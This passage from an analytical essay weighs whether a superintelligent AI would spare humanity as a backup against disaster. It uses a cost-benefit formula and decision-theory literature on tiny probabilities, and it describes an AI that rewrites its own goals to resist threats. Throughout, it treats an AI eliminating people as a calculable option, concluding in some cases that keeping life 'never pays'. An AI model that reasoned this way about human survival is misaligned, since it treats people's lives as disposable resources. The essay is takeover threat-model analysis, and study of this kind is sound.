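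The second objection is that opposite possibilities cancel out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* mentions a god who punishes those who wager on him and rewards those who don't. If that god is as likely as Pascal's, the wager gives no reason to believe. Many philosophers consider the possibility of rival gods a decisive objection. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, disputes the most ambitious version of it. For the AI, the opposite possibility is that the people it saves will destroy it.

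Turchin answers that the two sides aren't equal, because only killing people is irreversible and the AI could make the risk from people as low as it liked. This shows that the possibilities need not cancel exactly, but it doesn't show that the balance favours people. The balance in the formula is λq − r, and an AI that lowers r by taking away people's tools and knowledge also lowers q. When λq and r are both around 10⁻¹¹, nobody can tell from evidence which is larger.

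Larger stakes don't strengthen the case for keeping people as a backup, because v cancelled out of the formula. If the AI's future is a trillion times as valuable, being rescued is worth a trillion times as much, but being destroyed by people is also a trillion times as bad. Large stakes can justify using a fixed quantity of material to support people, because that quantity becomes a smaller share of the total, but they don't make people less dangerous to the AI.

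An AI might also refuse to reason this way. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an AI that wants paperclips. Someone claims to control the universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips everywhere unless the AI hands over a few resources. A one-in-a-trillion chance that the threat is real could be enough to make the AI comply. The paper suggests that the AI might change its own goals to become immune to such threats. All three authors also signed the 2023 letter to a future superintelligence, and some of the letter's arguments rest on remote possibilities, such as aliens watching how the superintelligence treats us. An AI that made itself immune to such threats might ignore those arguments as well.

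Philosophers have not found a satisfactory rule for handling tiny probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a dying person with a ticket for one more year of life. The devil offers to swap it for a 0.999 probability of ten years, then a 0.998 probability of 100 years, and so on. Each trade looks good, but the person dies that night after making 50,000 of them, which left less than one chance in 10²¹ of living any longer.

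Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has one of three unattractive implications. Under a reckless theory, any certain good is worth giving up for a tiny chance of something vast enough. Under a timid theory, it is sometimes right to refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight increase in risk. Under the third kind, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. For an agent that maximises expected value, timidity means there is an upper limit to how good things can get.

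Tarsney (2018) proposes a more permissive rule in *Exceeding Expectations*. An agent must choose one option over another only if it offers at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. When the agent is already very uncertain about outcomes, this rule requires many of the same choices as maximising expected value. But it doesn't require a choice whose advantage depends on a small enough chance of an extreme payoff. An AI that followed this rule could understand the backup argument and still be free to reject it.

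Some small yearly figures don't raise these problems. In case B, the chance that life rescues the AI is 10⁻¹¹ a year, but over the million years or so that matter to the AI it is about one in 100,000, and people buy insurance against risks of that size. An AI that rounded every yearly chance below one in a billion to zero would treat both rescue and revolt as impossible, and would get rid of people to save a hundred-billionth of its resources.

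### Errors that decide the answer

Several common mistakes can change the result by more than any reasonable disagreement about the evidence:

- Counting blackouts as total losses. A storm like that of 1859 may have a yearly chance of up to 1%, but the chance that it destroys every copy of a widely distributed AI is probably below one in a million. Using the first figure for λ makes life look at least 10,000 times as useful as it is.
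- Comparing life with having no backup at all. λ should include only the losses that remain after the AI has bought every machine backup worth having. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* makes the same point about trying to sell Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77, which fails if he can buy one more cheaply elsewhere.
- Using the survival of life as the chance of rescue. In the earlier example with four conditions, survivors were 90% likely, but a faithful return was only 2.25% likely.
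- Taking the cost from one plan and the benefit from another. Sealed habitats might need a hundred-billionth of the AI's resources, but they contain no wild species from which a new civilisation could evolve. Leaving the whole Earth alone costs 50 billion times as much.
- Treating a rival AI as no worse than no AI. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of a faithful return came with a 30% chance of a rival that did half as much harm as the return would do good. The effective value of q is then 0.1 − 0.15, or −0.05, and keeping life never pays, even if it is free.
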